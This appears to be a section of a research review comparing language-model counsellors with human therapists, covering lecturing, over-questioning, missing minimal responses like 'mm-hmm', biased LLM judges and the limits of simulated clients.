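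The researchers then replayed 27 sessions that clients had agreed to make public. Two researchers picked out the messages in which the client described the triggering event and the thoughts, feelings and behaviour around it, and matched these to GPT-4's questions by hand. If GPT-4 asked how a thought made the client feel, for example, they gave it the client's original answer, and they left out answers to anything it didn't ask about. In one original session, a client mentions that a training course will take three years longer than expected. The counsellor writes "Oh wow... 3 years??", and the client explains that these are on top of four years already planned. GPT-4 did not follow up, so the explanation is missing from its version.

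Three licensed clinical psychologists judged the 27 human sessions and the 27 replayed ones, using the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, written comments and interviews. Nobody told them which session was which. But they knew from the form for comparing each pair that one counsellor was an AI, and they could probably tell which one from the difference in style.

The reviewers mainly complained that GPT-4 lectured. It explained CBT at length and told clients what was wrong with their thinking and how to fix it. One psychologist described a session in which it imposed a solution without first asking the client for ideas, and wrote that CBT is "not something that is 'done' to someone". The human counsellors, who were laypeople, were better than the model at guided discovery. They more often asked clients to find their own thinking errors and come up with a healthier thought, and helped only when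 the client got stuck.

GPT-4 also missed chances to ask questions. One client mentioned panic attacks, a child and cultural values at different points in the session. The human counsellor asked whether the attacks were recent, learned that the client had just become a father, and explored what his culture expected of fathers. GPT-4 asked about none of this. According to Iftikhar and colleagues, it tended to treat everything a client disclosed as equally important, and several reviewers complained that its summaries seemed to repeat every detail.

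GPT-4 followed CBT more closely than the human counsellors did. It set a clear agenda, stayed on the subject and taught the method, while the humans drifted into small talk and stories about themselves. One took a break during a session to feed a neighbour's dog. The psychologists thought some of the small talk helped build trust and some of it wasted the client's time. Overall, Iftikhar and colleagues rate the human sessions as moderately effective but uneven, and GPT-4's as less effective.

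Iftikhar and colleagues also report that GPT-4 struggled to sustain turn-taking. The flaw in the design affects this finding most, because the client in a replayed session cannot object, interrupt or ask what a term means. The researchers also dropped every elaboration that GPT-4 had not asked for, so its sessions contain less of the client's talk. They accept that real clients would probably have answered GPT-4 differently, so they don't publish the numerical ratings. They argue that a reader can still check whether the counsellor asked what the client thought would help. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether a live session would have had more turn-taking.

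The counsellors' own 110 sessions are better evidence on this point because a real person was answering the model. One counsellor said that it "speeds through the method without any back-and-forth". Another noticed that it named three thinking errors in a row towards the end, and a third wanted some space to process what had come up. These counsellors had written the prompt themselves and spent months trying to fix such problems, so the lecturing did not come from a careless prompt. But they were judging a machine that might one day do their work, which Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge as a possible conflict of interest. The public sessions may also favour the humans, because clients decided afterwards whether to share a session and were probably more willing to share one that went well.

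### Matching the client's wording

People who get on well in conversation tend to become more alike in their words and style, which linguists call entrainment. In *Using Linguistic Entrainment to Evaluate Large Language Models*, Kian, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model does this with live clients. Twenty-six university students did CBT homework exercises with GPT-3.5 for up to 15 days, some with a chatbot and some with a robot that ran on the same model. The researchers excluded anyone with signs of moderately severe or severe depression. For comparison, they used 39 transcripts of sessions with trained CBT therapists and 30 exchanges from mental-health forums on Reddit.

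They used two measures, language style matching and nCLiD. Language style matching compares how often two speakers use function words such as "the", "of" and "but", and higher scores mean a closer match. nCLiD compares meaning. For each turn by one speaker, it measures how far the words in each of the other speaker's next few turns are from it in meaning, and keeps the smallest distance. It averages these distances and divides by a correction for similarity that would arise anyway, for example because both people are discussing the same topic. Lower scores mean closer entrainment.

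| Measure | CBT therapists | Reddit members | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style matching (higher is closer) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| nCLiD (lower is closer) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

GPT-3.5 came last on both, behind people with no training. Kian and colleagues also noticed that it kept structuring its replies the same way, which would leave little room for the student's own wording.

Kian and colleagues ran a check on nCLiD that makes the size of the gap harder to interpret. They replaced GPT-3.5's replies with ones it gave in an unrelated conversation, which should destroy any real responsiveness, but the score only rose from 0.335 to 0.346. The gap between GPT-3.5 and the therapists is almost five times that increase, so most of the gap probably comes from other differences between the three sets of conversations. The therapists were speaking in full sessions, the students were doing short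 set exercises, and the Reddit members were writing posts at their leisure. The researchers list these differences among the study's limitations.

The students' own behaviour is more relevant to turn-taking. Students in conversations with closer style matching also disclosed more and took a more active part, and style matching accounted for about 72% of the variation in active engagement. This doesn't show that a model gets people to open up by adapting its wording, because a student who answers "yes" or "not really" uses hardly any function words and would score low on both matching and engagement whatever the model did.

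### Three 2026 models that keep asking

In August 2026, Baldo and colleagues ran a next-turn test on recent models, using transcripts of real sessions from a commercial collection. The sessions were in CBT and related therapies, and some were demonstrations for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra each wrote the therapist's next turn four times at every point. An LLM judge labelled these turns with the ten moves that five psychologists had used to label the real sessions. The researchers then had the same models lead whole sessions with simulated clients. The table gives the percentage of counsellor turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models. A turn can contain more than one move.

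| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Skill-building (teaching or practising a skill on the spot) | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Suggestion (planning a concrete step) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Challenge to a belief | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
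| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Goal-setting | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Checking how the session is going | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Strengthening motivation to change | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The therapists reflected about twice as often as they asked questions, whereas the models, continuing the same sessions, asked questions about three and a half times as often as they reflected. The models made suggestions about as often as the therapists did, so their extra questions replaced reflections and teaching. The psychologists had agreed well on inquiry and reflection, so that contrast is fairly reliable. The motivation figures in the last row of the table are less reliable, because agreement there was only 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on interpretation was a modest 0.45.

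In one session, a client says their marriage recently ended and they have felt depressed and anxious since. The therapist proposes starting with the depression and asks whether that sounds all right. Of 16 model replies to the same turn, 14 only asked a question, such as how long ago the divorce had happened. In another session, a client who has put off setting some pay rates at work agrees to return to the problem. The therapist starts an exercise by asking the client to imagine having just announced the new rates. Of 18 model replies, 16 only asked a question, such as what the worst outcome might be.

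It is reasonable for a model to ask when a divorce happened, and therapists who read chatbot replies for Scholich and colleagues wanted that sort of question. Baldo and colleagues say they aim to show differences between the models' choices and the therapists' without judging them. They are concerned about how these questions add up. They found many places where the client had already given enough detail to move on, but the models kept asking about the same topic while the therapist turned to something practical.

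GLM asked questions less often than the other two models, and its overall pattern was about half as far from the human one. Across the three models, when a model had four tries at a turn, at least one matched the therapist's move 55% of the time. A perfect score would be unrealistic because the psychologists often disagreed about which move a therapist had made.

The prompt may account for much of the questioning. It limits each turn to two sentences and one action, "ask a question, OR reflect, OR propose a focus". It also allows a turn to be a single question with no preamble, tells the model to dig into specifics, and warns it against echoing the client's phrases. A model that follows these instructions will ask many questions, must be careful with reflections, and has little room to explain how avoidance keeps anxiety going. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the questioning may come from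 how developers train assistants, but they did not test a looser prompt, so we can't tell how much of it is due to training.

The human figures are also affected by how the judge was instructed to count a lone "okay", which it treats as reflection. Therapists say "okay" all the time in spoken sessions, so some of the 56.6% must be these small acknowledgements, which a model limited to two typed sentences has less reason to write. Therapists in the room could also see the client's face. Baldo and colleagues, who all list Sword Health as an affiliation, propose a remedy that offers the moves to the model as tools, and it brought the model closer to the human pattern. That gives them some interest in finding a gap, although they publish their prompts in enough detail for others to check.

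### When the model leads the session

A model that continues a human therapist's session can copy the therapist's plan. To see what the models would do without a plan to copy, Baldo and colleagues invented 40 clients based on topics from the real transcripts and had GPT-5.2 play them. Each model led a whole session of at least 40 exchanges with every client.

The models asked less and reflected more when they led the conversation themselves. GPT 5.6 Terra changed the most. Its share of inquiry fell by nearly half and its share of reflection tripled. The average for interpretation rose to 14.3%, about four times the therapists' rate. So the 64.4% for inquiry, measured when models joined someone else's session, is a poor guide to how the same model would respond in a user's own conversation.

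Skill-building almost disappeared, falling from 7.6% to 0.3%. In the real sessions, the models had kept an exercise going when the therapist had already started it, but left alone they hardly ever began one. The judge counts every line of a role-play as skill-building, so a few long exercises can produce a figure like the therapists' 8.3%. Even so, a client who needs to practise saying no to a boss would get very little practice from these models. Psychoeducation recovered slightly, mostly because of GPT 5.6 Terra, and stayed below the human rate. (The prompt told the models that they had met the client before, which gives them less reason to explain the basics again.)

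Suggestions were somewhat more frequent than in the human sessions, and their timing may also have changed. In one of the paper's few examples, a human therapist plans a step with the client 42% of the way through the session, spends about 55 turns mostly on questions, and returns to planning at 86%. In a session that GLM led, planning appears at 53%, 58%, 62%, 67%, 69% and 91%. Baldo and colleagues describe this as anxiety to take action. However, they chose the examples to illustrate the point, and the simulated client had instructions to answer any suggestion with several messages of questions and doubts, which would keep almost any therapist on the subject.

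The simulated client also wrote only one or two short sentences at a time and never ran out of things to say, because it was prompted not to end the session early. The psychologists found these sessions harder to label than real ones. Their agreement was 0.52 on a sample of sessions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 led, compared with 0.63 on the human transcripts.

### Too much advice or too many questions

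Chiu and colleagues found that models gave too much advice and asked too few questions, while Baldo and colleagues found that they asked too many. The best-supported explanation for this difference is the prompt. When Chiu and colleagues added an instruction to focus more on questions that let clients describe their experiences, the share of GPT-4's replies with such questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. Human therapists averaged about 44%, judging from the paper's other figures. A separate instruction to offer fewer solutions cut GPT-4's problem-solving from 47.6% to 26.5%. Other models followed these instructions less reliably, and GPT-3.5 hardly reduced its problem-solving.

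The lecturing in the replayed sessions fits the same explanation. In their prompt, the peer counsellors told GPT-4 to explain how thoughts influence feelings and behaviour, and to guide clients to identify and challenge their unhelpful thoughts. GPT-4 explained thoroughly but guided clients badly. Baldo and colleagues' prompt has no instruction to explain anything.

Reply length also affects the results. A 150-word reply has room for sympathy, a reflection, some teaching and five tips, so a coder will find advice in it whatever else it contains. Limited to two sentences and one function, the 2026 models mostly produced questions, with an average of 1.07 moves per turn. A model with the same underlying habits could therefore appear too ready to advise in one study and too ready to ask questions in another.

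Differences between the coding schemes widen the gap between the results. Chiu and colleagues looked for reflections on six specific things, such as emotions, needs and strengths, so a bare "okay" would probably not have counted. Models reflected more than humans under that scheme, but far less under the one that accepts "okay". Results on advice are a little easier to compare because both schemes look for concrete proposals, though the 2026 scheme puts in-session exercises in a separate category.

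Having a human therapist's replies to copy can explain some of the restraint the 2026 models showed, but not the difference between the two studies. Chiu and colleagues also gave their models real transcripts and even told them to mirror the therapist's earlier style. Their models still rushed to solve problems. In the simulated sessions, where the 2026 models had no therapist to copy, their rate of suggestions rose only from 4.9% to 6.7%.

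Training on counselling dialogues also makes models ask more questions. *DiaCBT* (2025) compares a standard model with three trained on such dialogues, using simulated clients. The standard model often gave general advice and asked 4.5 questions per session, while the trained models asked between 7.2 and 9.0. The trained models also gave shorter replies, averaging as little as 31 on the paper's measure, compared with 61 for the standard model. But their sessions were longer, so the difference in questions per turn was much smaller, with about 0.66 for the standard model and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the trained ones. Like the models that Baldo and colleagues tested, the trained models used less psychoeducation than the human sessions did. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes a model trained with automatic rewards for its replies, which came to answer mostly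 with questions, while the human counsellors had made more statements.

Newer general-purpose models may also give advice less readily than GPT-4 did, but these studies can't confirm it. Chiu and colleagues tested models from 2023 with a loose prompt, and Baldo and colleagues tested models from 2026 with a strict one. Neither group ran an old and a new model on the same transcripts with the same instructions.

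## Brief listening replies such as "I see"

The comparisons so far provide little information about the shortest replies, because contests for the best answer don't include them and some coders count them as reflections. Qi's paper, which came out in August 2026 and was accepted at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, is entirely about these replies, known as minimal responses. Qi counted them in seven collections of counselling dialogues, then tested whether models write them at moments when a human counsellor did.

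### Counting them in seven collections

Qi combined fixed rules with a language model to identify minimal responses, because other turns, such as "Why?" and "See you Tuesday", can be just as short. For English, the rules applied the length limits described earlier. For Chinese and Japanese, they allowed a reply of up to 15 characters if the client's next turn had at least ten. They also removed turns with wording typical of questions, suggestions, thanks, apologies, greetings or appointments. Qi then gave GPT-5.4-mini each remaining turn with the preceding conversation and the client's next turn. The model separated bare signals of listening ("Mm-hmm") and brief sympathetic or reflective remarks ("You felt completely alone") from other short turns, such as an "okay" that accepts a proposal. Qi counted the listening signals and the brief remarks.

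The word lists are crude. The English list excludes "I'm so sorry" and "Go on" because it treats "sorry" as an apology and "go on" as a prompt, although both replies leave the client free to continue. The Chinese rules, however, count a reply that means "Mm, go ahead". As a result, the counts are probably a little low, and they are not perfectly comparable between languages.

Language models wrote four of the collections, and human counsellors supplied the counsellor's side of the other three. The table shows Qi's counts next to the average number of client–counsellor exchanges per dialogue, which comes from *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026).

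| Collection | Language | Source of the counsellor's turns | Exchanges per dialogue | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmileChat | Chinese | Language model | 5.6 | Near zero |
| CPsyCounD | Chinese | Language model | 7.9 | Near zero |
| CACTUS | English | Language model | 15.0 | Near zero |
| PsyDTCorpus | Chinese | Language model | 18.1 | Near zero |
| PsyDial-D4 | Chinese | Counsellors, typing | 37.8 | About 4–5% |
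| KokoroChat | Japanese | Counsellors, typing | 35.5 | About 4–5% |
| AnnoMI | English | Counsellors, speaking | 36.1 | About 21% |

At these rates, a client gets one or two minimal responses in an hour of typed counselling, and seven or eight in one of AnnoMI's filmed conversations. Counsellors who type use them in only about one turn in twenty, so a chatbot that never writes one differs little from them in this respect.

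The 21% figure depends heavily on how people transcribe speech. In one AnnoMI conversation, a client says they have smoked for 40 years, since they were 14. The counsellor says "Mm-hmm", and the client continues the same sentence, adding that they have quit a couple of times. The transcript lists the "Mm-hmm" as a separate turn. Something similar can happen in text if the client presses send halfway through a thought. In one example, a Japanese counsellor asks what the client's boss is like. The client writes that the boss explains what the work is for, and ends the message with "but". The counsellor types the equivalent of "uh-huh", and the client then adds that the boss never explains how to do the work.

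The label "human" needs some qualification for these three collections. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classes two of them as semi-real. AnnoMI consists of demonstrations performed by professionals. In PsyDial, the counsellors' turns are real, but a model rewrote the clients' turns to protect their privacy (Qiu and Lan, *PsyDial*). This affects the Chinese count, because a reply qualifies only if the client's next turn is long enough, and the model's rewriting determined the length of those turns. In KokoroChat, trained counsellors played the clients.

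Two other counts suggest that Qi's figures for typed sessions are about right. In *Beyond Reflection*, Inaba (2026) used a model to label all 306,495 counsellor messages in KokoroChat, and 6.7% of them only signalled listening. That is slightly above Qi's figure even though it leaves out brief sympathetic remarks, but Inaba counted single messages without merging them into turns and didn't require the client to continue. Qi and Inaba work together, so this is not a fully independent check. In *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) had people code Chinese sessions, probably the ones PsyDial is based on, since both collections contain 2,382. "Minimal encouragement" made up 12% of the counsellors' labels and averaged 2.5 characters. The coders labelled individual sentences, so they also counted a "mm" before a question, which Qi's rules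 exclude.

### Why model-written dialogues lack them

The source material partly explains why the models rarely produce brief listening replies. *SMILE* (2023) reports that ChatGPT created SmileChat by rewriting posts and their written answers from a Chinese mental-health forum as conversations. Written answers to strangers don't contain "mm-hmm". ChatGPT also had to fit the whole problem and answer into about six exchanges, so every counsellor turn had to advance the conversation.

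The longer synthetic dialogues also lack minimal responses, and there the counsellor's habit of ending turns with a question seems to matter more. In PsyDTCorpus, 67% of counsellor turns end with a question mark, and in CPsyCounD 44% do. Qi and Inaba print one conversation in which a woman feels guilty about the small presents her boyfriend gives her. All ten of the counsellor's replies end in a question, usually after a sentence of sympathy or praise, so she is never free to choose what comes next. When she says that she has always valued fairness, for example, the counsellor praises her sense of responsibility and asks how her boyfriend sees it.

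Models also leave out small acknowledgements when they write the client's turns. Qi and Inaba took 500 dialogues from each of the four synthetic collections and found just one client turn, out of about 26,500, that only signalled listening. Such turns made up 8.8% of client turns in KokoroChat and 12.4% in AnnoMI. PsyDial gives the clearest comparison, because a model rewrote its client turns but its counsellor turns are real. Only 0.2% of its client turns were minimal responses, while its counsellors gave them at about the same rate as counsellors in KokoroChat. The model that labelled these turns agreed only moderately with human coders, but that can't explain differences this large.

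Newer generators also produce few brief listening replies. Gong and colleagues coded ten collections of counselling dialogue with a scheme that normally puts these replies in a leftover category, along with greetings and small talk. That category made up 41% of counsellor turns in AnnoMI and 10.5% in PsyDial, but between 0.4% and 6.1% in the eight synthetic collections, one of which was generated by GPT-5.

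### Writing a brief reply and knowing when to

A model might behave differently when it responds to a human's words than when it writes both sides of a conversation. For the generation test, Qi selected moments when the counsellor had given a minimal response, with 300 from PsyDial, 300 from KokoroChat and others from AnnoMI. Each model read the conversation up to that point and wrote the counsellor's next turn.

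GPT-5.4 did this under two prompts. The general prompt told it to act as a professional counsellor and write the next response. The other told it to rely mainly on short replies such as "Mm-hmm" or "I see" while the client was describing feelings or experiences, and to write more only when necessary. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each reply worked as a minimal response.

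| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0% | 0% |
| Told to prefer minimal responses | 97% | 82% |

Qi chose these moments because a counsellor had said very little there, but a reflection or a question might have served the client equally well. Nobody asked a second counsellor what they would have written. Still, GPT-5.4 gave no minimal responses in either language, whereas we would expect about 12 in 300 replies if it gave them only as often as human counsellors do over a whole session (4% of turns).

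The 97% is much weaker evidence, because the instruction reveals the expected answer. The test includes only moments when the human counsellor gave a minimal response, so a program that always printed "mm-hmm" would do at least as well. Qi concludes that strong models can write minimal responses but don't reliably judge when they are appropriate. The results support the first claim well. On the second, they show that GPT-5.4 doesn't choose a minimal response unprompted, but not whether it would overuse them when instructed.

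In an hour of typed counselling, a client describes feelings or experiences in most turns, so a model that followed the instruction literally might write "I see" 20 times where a human counsellor would write it once or twice. Qi warns that constant repetition may feel mechanical or irritating. A better test would run both prompts at every counsellor turn of a session and count misplaced as well as missing minimal responses.

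Gong and colleagues offer indirect evidence that timing is harder to prompt for. They had GPT-4o write whole conversations, with and without an instruction that the counsellor should respond closely to each client turn. They measured how much the counsellor's choice of strategy helps to predict the client's next level of distress once the current level is known. This was 0.039 bits in real peer-support chats, compared with 0.007 in GPT-4o's conversations with the original prompt and 0.013 with the added instruction. For the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the instruction closed less than 15% of the gap with real chats. All of these models also wrote the client's turns, so the result may not apply to a chatbot talking with a real person.

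Qi also tested models that other teams had trained specifically for counselling. SoulChat2.0 and MindChat learned from synthetic dialogues, and models of this kind did particularly badly, giving longer replies with more information. Two others, KokoroChat-Full and PsyDial-Pi4, learned from the Japanese and Chinese sessions with human counsellors. Qi retrained both after removing every session that had supplied a test item, so they could not have memorised the test replies. The poor results of the synthetic group fit the near-zero counts in the table, since a model can hardly learn a reply that its examples leave out. But the teams also started from different general-purpose models, so the training dialogues may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.4, which had no special counselling training, also scored zero under the general prompt.

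### Low marks for saying little

Qi also had the same two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score the replies for risk of interrupting the client, from 0 to 5, and for overall quality. The quality score came from a rubric that another team had published with CPsyCounD. It is the average of the scores for comprehensiveness (up to 2 points), professionalism (up to 3), authenticity (up to 3) and safety (up to 1).

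The LLM judges found that the human counsellors' replies hardly interrupted the client, yet gave them low marks for quality. Across models, prompts and languages, sets of replies that interrupted more scored higher for quality (a correlation of 0.89), while those with more minimal responses scored lower (−0.86). Qi takes this as a sign that LLM judges may undervalue minimal responses.

Brief listening replies score low largely because of the rubric. "Mm-hmm" gets nothing for comprehensiveness, so even with full marks for everything else it scores only 1.75 out of 2.25. The judges also saw all the models' replies side by side, which makes a two-character reply look inadequate. When asked whether a reply would interrupt the client, the same judges readily recognised the merit of a short one.

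The interruption scores also have a weakness. The judges saw the client's next message, which the client had written after a human counsellor said almost nothing. A longer reply therefore seems to interrupt a client who had more to say, even if that client would have been happy to answer a question. This partly explains the strong correlation between quality and interruption, although the low quality scores for brief replies don't depend on it.

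LLM judges and human experts have also disagreed about related qualities. *StoryMI* (2026) generated motivational interviewing dialogues, which LLM judges gave uniformly high marks for naturalness and adherence to the method. Human experts were more discriminating and gave the GPT-written dialogues only 3.2 out of 5 for naturalness.

Developers use such scores to decide which model is better. In *CounselTraj*, the judges GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave SoulChat2.0, which learned from synthetic dialogues, an average of 3.24 out of 5 for single replies. PsyDial-Pi4, which learned from real counsellors, got 2.59. The judges may have marked down brevity, or PsyDial-Pi4 may be the worse model, though it did score higher than MindChat, which got 2.34.

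In KokoroChat, counsellors who played the client rated each hour-long session afterwards, and they did not mark their partners down for brief listening replies. Based on Inaba's counts, the top-rated third of sessions had about four such replies per session, and the bottom third had a little over two. Counsellors in the top third also sent more messages overall, about 53 against 41, so they may simply have been more active. The share of brief listening replies had no relationship with how far the client's distress fell during the session (a correlation of 0.003).

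When the listener is an AI, small signals may matter less than the words around them. In *TANDE* (2026), young adults talked to an avatar that nodded, made short spoken acknowledgements or stayed still. Rapport, perceived empathy and engagement did not differ significantly between the three versions. But all three gave full replies generated by the same model with the same prompt, and the acknowledgements were added to those replies. The experiment did not test saying "I see" in place of a full reply, as a counsellor does.

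## Whole conversations led by a chatbot

When a chatbot leads a whole conversation, its replies affect what the client says next, which tests on real transcripts cannot show. If it never asks the client with the silent sister what happened between them, it may never learn about the remark over money. A long reply may also lead the client to write less, or to respond to only one tip out of five, which leaves the chatbot with less information for its next turn.

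Researchers often use simulated clients for these studies, as Baldo and colleagues did for the sessions their three models led. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) also tested a GPT-4o chatbot on artificial users. With simulated clients, nobody is harmed if a model handles a crisis badly, and researchers can test every model on the same client. Other researchers have used real people as clients, usually people with mild problems.

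### Four models and a dementia diagnosis

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested four models on the same crisis, in which a client with no family or friends for support has learned that day that a close relative has dementia. GPT-4.1 played seven such clients, who differed in personality, how they cope with bad news, and how much they dislike being told what to do. The researchers put these traits into the prompt as questionnaire items that the client would or would not agree with, such as one about staying in bed when ill. One pair of clients differed only in gender, and another only in age (59 and 91).

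Each client had one conversation with each of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from 2025. The models had only a minimal system prompt, with no instructions to be brief or to act as a therapist. The 28 conversations had at most ten turns per side. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, rated the models' crisis skills and counted behaviours that crisis counsellors try to avoid.

| Model | Words per turn | Talk-to-listen ratio | Premature problem-solving per conversation | Crisis skills (out of 36) |
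|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 276 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 1.88 | 0.71 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 3.26 | 4.29 | 19.6 |

The paper's results table labels the word counts only as a mean, which could be per turn or per conversation. The discussion section describes them as the average length of a turn, and the other results support this. GPT-4.1 averaged 4.7 turns of more than 160 words per conversation. Those turns alone total more than 750 words, so its mean of 313 words cannot be for a whole conversation.

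Across the four models, 89% of turns were longer than 160 words, about the length of the list of tips for the client with the silent sister. This percentage and the counts of long turns imply that conversations lasted about five exchanges, well short of the limit. Someone who had just heard the diagnosis would therefore have had to read about 1,500 words from GPT-4.1, or about 2,800 from Mistral Medium.

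All four models wrote more than the client did. The ratios are imprecise because there were only seven clients, but even the lower bound of DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval is 1.24. Mistral Medium's interval (2.69 to 3.84) lies entirely above those of the other three, whose ratios are too close to rank.

### Sympathy first, then advice

The models differed much more in premature problem-solving than in response length. The averages correspond to 30 instances for Mistral Medium over its seven conversations, seven for GPT-4.1, and five each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, so Mistral Medium offered solutions too early in nearly every turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek did so less than once per conversation on average, and the judge accepted the timing of any other advice they gave. The abstract's claim that the four models "failed alike" fits their response length better than the timing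 of their advice.

The judge also looked for turns in which the client disclosed something painful and the model moved on without acknowledging it. It found none in the 28 conversations. This fits what therapists told Scholich and colleagues about the chatbots of 2024, which was that they liked the sympathetic openings but not the next few paragraphs. Counting missing acknowledgements doesn't detect a 300-word turn that acknowledges grief in its first sentence but leaves the client little chance to say more about it, because several paragraphs on care plans follow.

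The models also differed in how they explored. GPT-4.1 had about 1.8 turns of reflection for every turn of inquiry, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly four turns of inquiry for every turn of reflection. In five of Mistral Medium's seven conversations, the judge classified no turns as questions. The judge could give each turn only one label, however, so the count may leave out questions that came at the end of long explanations.

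Fonseca and colleagues object to long turns because acute stress narrows attention and leaves less working memory for new information. Guidance on crisis support accordingly recommends listening and calming before giving information or making plans. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it, since a simulated client has no working memory to overload. They also did not have a human counsellor talk to the same seven clients, so the study shows that the models wrote more than their clients, but not how much more they wrote than a counsellor would have.

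A single judge also gave all the scores, and it comes from the same company as GPT-4.1. It didn't obviously favour GPT-4.1, which came second overall, behind DeepSeek and almost level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word counts and ratios are the study's most reliable results because they don't depend on the judge.

The emotional results are harder to believe. GPT-5.4 estimated each client's stress and mood from the client's first two and last two messages. Stress and negative feelings fell and positive feelings rose with all four models, and the differences between models could be due to chance. Mistral Medium wrote nearly 600 words at a time and gave early advice in almost every turn, yet its clients' negative feelings fell more (0.51 points on a 5-point scale) than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5's clients (0.23). Long replies and early advice may do little harm, but it is at least as likely that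 simulated clients seem calmer by the end whatever the chatbot writes. Fonseca and colleagues warn that the apparent improvement may partly come from clients echoing the model's language.

### How much a simulated client writes

These simulated clients wrote long messages, which lowers the talk-to-listen ratios. Dividing each model's words per turn by its ratio gives client turns of roughly 150 to 190 words. Few people who have just had terrible news would type that much five times in a row. In a German collection of practice counselling chats between students, messages averaged about 25 words. If the client had written 25 words per turn and the models' turns had stayed the same length, the ratios would have been between 11 and 23 instead of between 1.8 and 3.3. The actual ratios might be lower than that, because the models might write less in reply to shorter messages, but the published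 ratios probably still make the models look better at listening than they would be with a real person.

An older study shows how much the length of a simulated client's replies depends on the model that plays the client. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called ClientCAST. It used 300 counselling transcripts from public video sites, from which a model extracted each client's problems, symptoms and personality. A model then played each client in a new session with a different therapist and afterwards filled in questionnaires about the session. The researchers gave this model the original transcript to imitate and instructed it to behave as if in a parallel universe.

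The table gives the average length of a client's turn, apparently in words, in sessions where a language model also played the therapist.

| Who played the client | Length of a client turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.9 |
| The human clients in the original sessions | 22.6 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 37.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.8 |

These are the lengths of clients' messages, not therapists', so they don't show how long the models' replies were in 2024. A talk-to-listen ratio is almost meaningless without information about the client, because a therapist who always wrote 40 words would have a ratio of 0.5 with the Claude client and 5.3 with the GPT-3.5 client.

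Simulated clients are not always talkative. In one of the published extracts, Llama 3 plays a client whose employer caught them stealing. Asked what was going through their mind, the client says, "I don't know, it just happened". This is much closer to how a reluctant client talks than a 170-word message, presumably because the model had a real client's transcript to copy. The simulated relatives in the dementia study were based only on a list of traits and some biographical facts.

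### Clients who disclose quickly and rarely object

Matching the length of a real client's turns would not be enough, because simulated clients also use their turns differently. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) compared 64 practice chats between students (the source of the 25-word average above) with 74 chats in which students counselled a client played by Mixtral 8×7B. Both kinds of client worked from the same case studies. A trained classifier sorted every sentence by its function.

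| Share of the client's sentences | Students playing clients | Mixtral playing clients |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and clarifying the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Help and problem-solving | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Closing formalities | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Rudolph and colleagues attribute the gap to how the simulation works. The prompt contains the problem, and the model playing the client discloses it readily, so the conversation reaches solutions sooner. A real client often can't state the problem neatly at first. The client with the silent sister first talks about lost sleep and unanswered calls, and only later mentions the remark about money. If a prompt had listed the remark as a biographical fact, a model playing her might well have included it in the opening message.

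This is a serious problem for research on the timing of advice, because simulated clients tend to make a model that advises early look better than it is. If the client has already explained everything, early advice does less damage and an LLM judge is less likely to call it premature. A chatbot that asks no questions also misses little information when the client volunteers the answers.

The student counsellors changed as well. With a simulated client, they used 36% of their sentences to reflect or clarify facts, up from 26%, and 12% to steer the conversation, down from 23%. Their problem-solving increased as the chat went on with fellow students, but rose much less with Mixtral. The three models Baldo and colleagues tested also reflected more and asked less once they moved from real transcripts to simulated clients, and part of that change may have come from the clients rather than from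 the models leading the conversation.

The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of chats came from partly different groups of students on different platforms, and the "human clients" were students acting out a case. Real clients have more reason to hold things back than students playing a role, so the true gap could be wider.

Resistance is even harder to simulate. Wang and colleagues scored how well their simulated clients displayed their assigned profiles, with 1 as a perfect score. The clients displayed symptoms fairly well (0.69 to 0.90, depending on the model) but personality less well (0.57 to 0.78), and resistance towards the therapist was among the least consistent traits. When humans played the therapist for ten of the clients, those clients displayed their personalities better. A model acting as therapist may therefore make a simulated client blander, although ten clients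 is a small sample and human annotators, rather than a program, scored those sessions.

Fonseca and colleagues took more care than most to give their simulated clients distinct personalities. Four language models estimated each client's traits from the transcripts, without seeing the personality profiles. With GPT-4.1 as the client, the estimates correlated with the profiles at 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the researchers removed the profiles from the prompt. But clients with extreme profiles seemed more moderate than their profiles specified. A client can also match its questionnaire scores without behaving like a person in distress, particularly when other language models judge the match.

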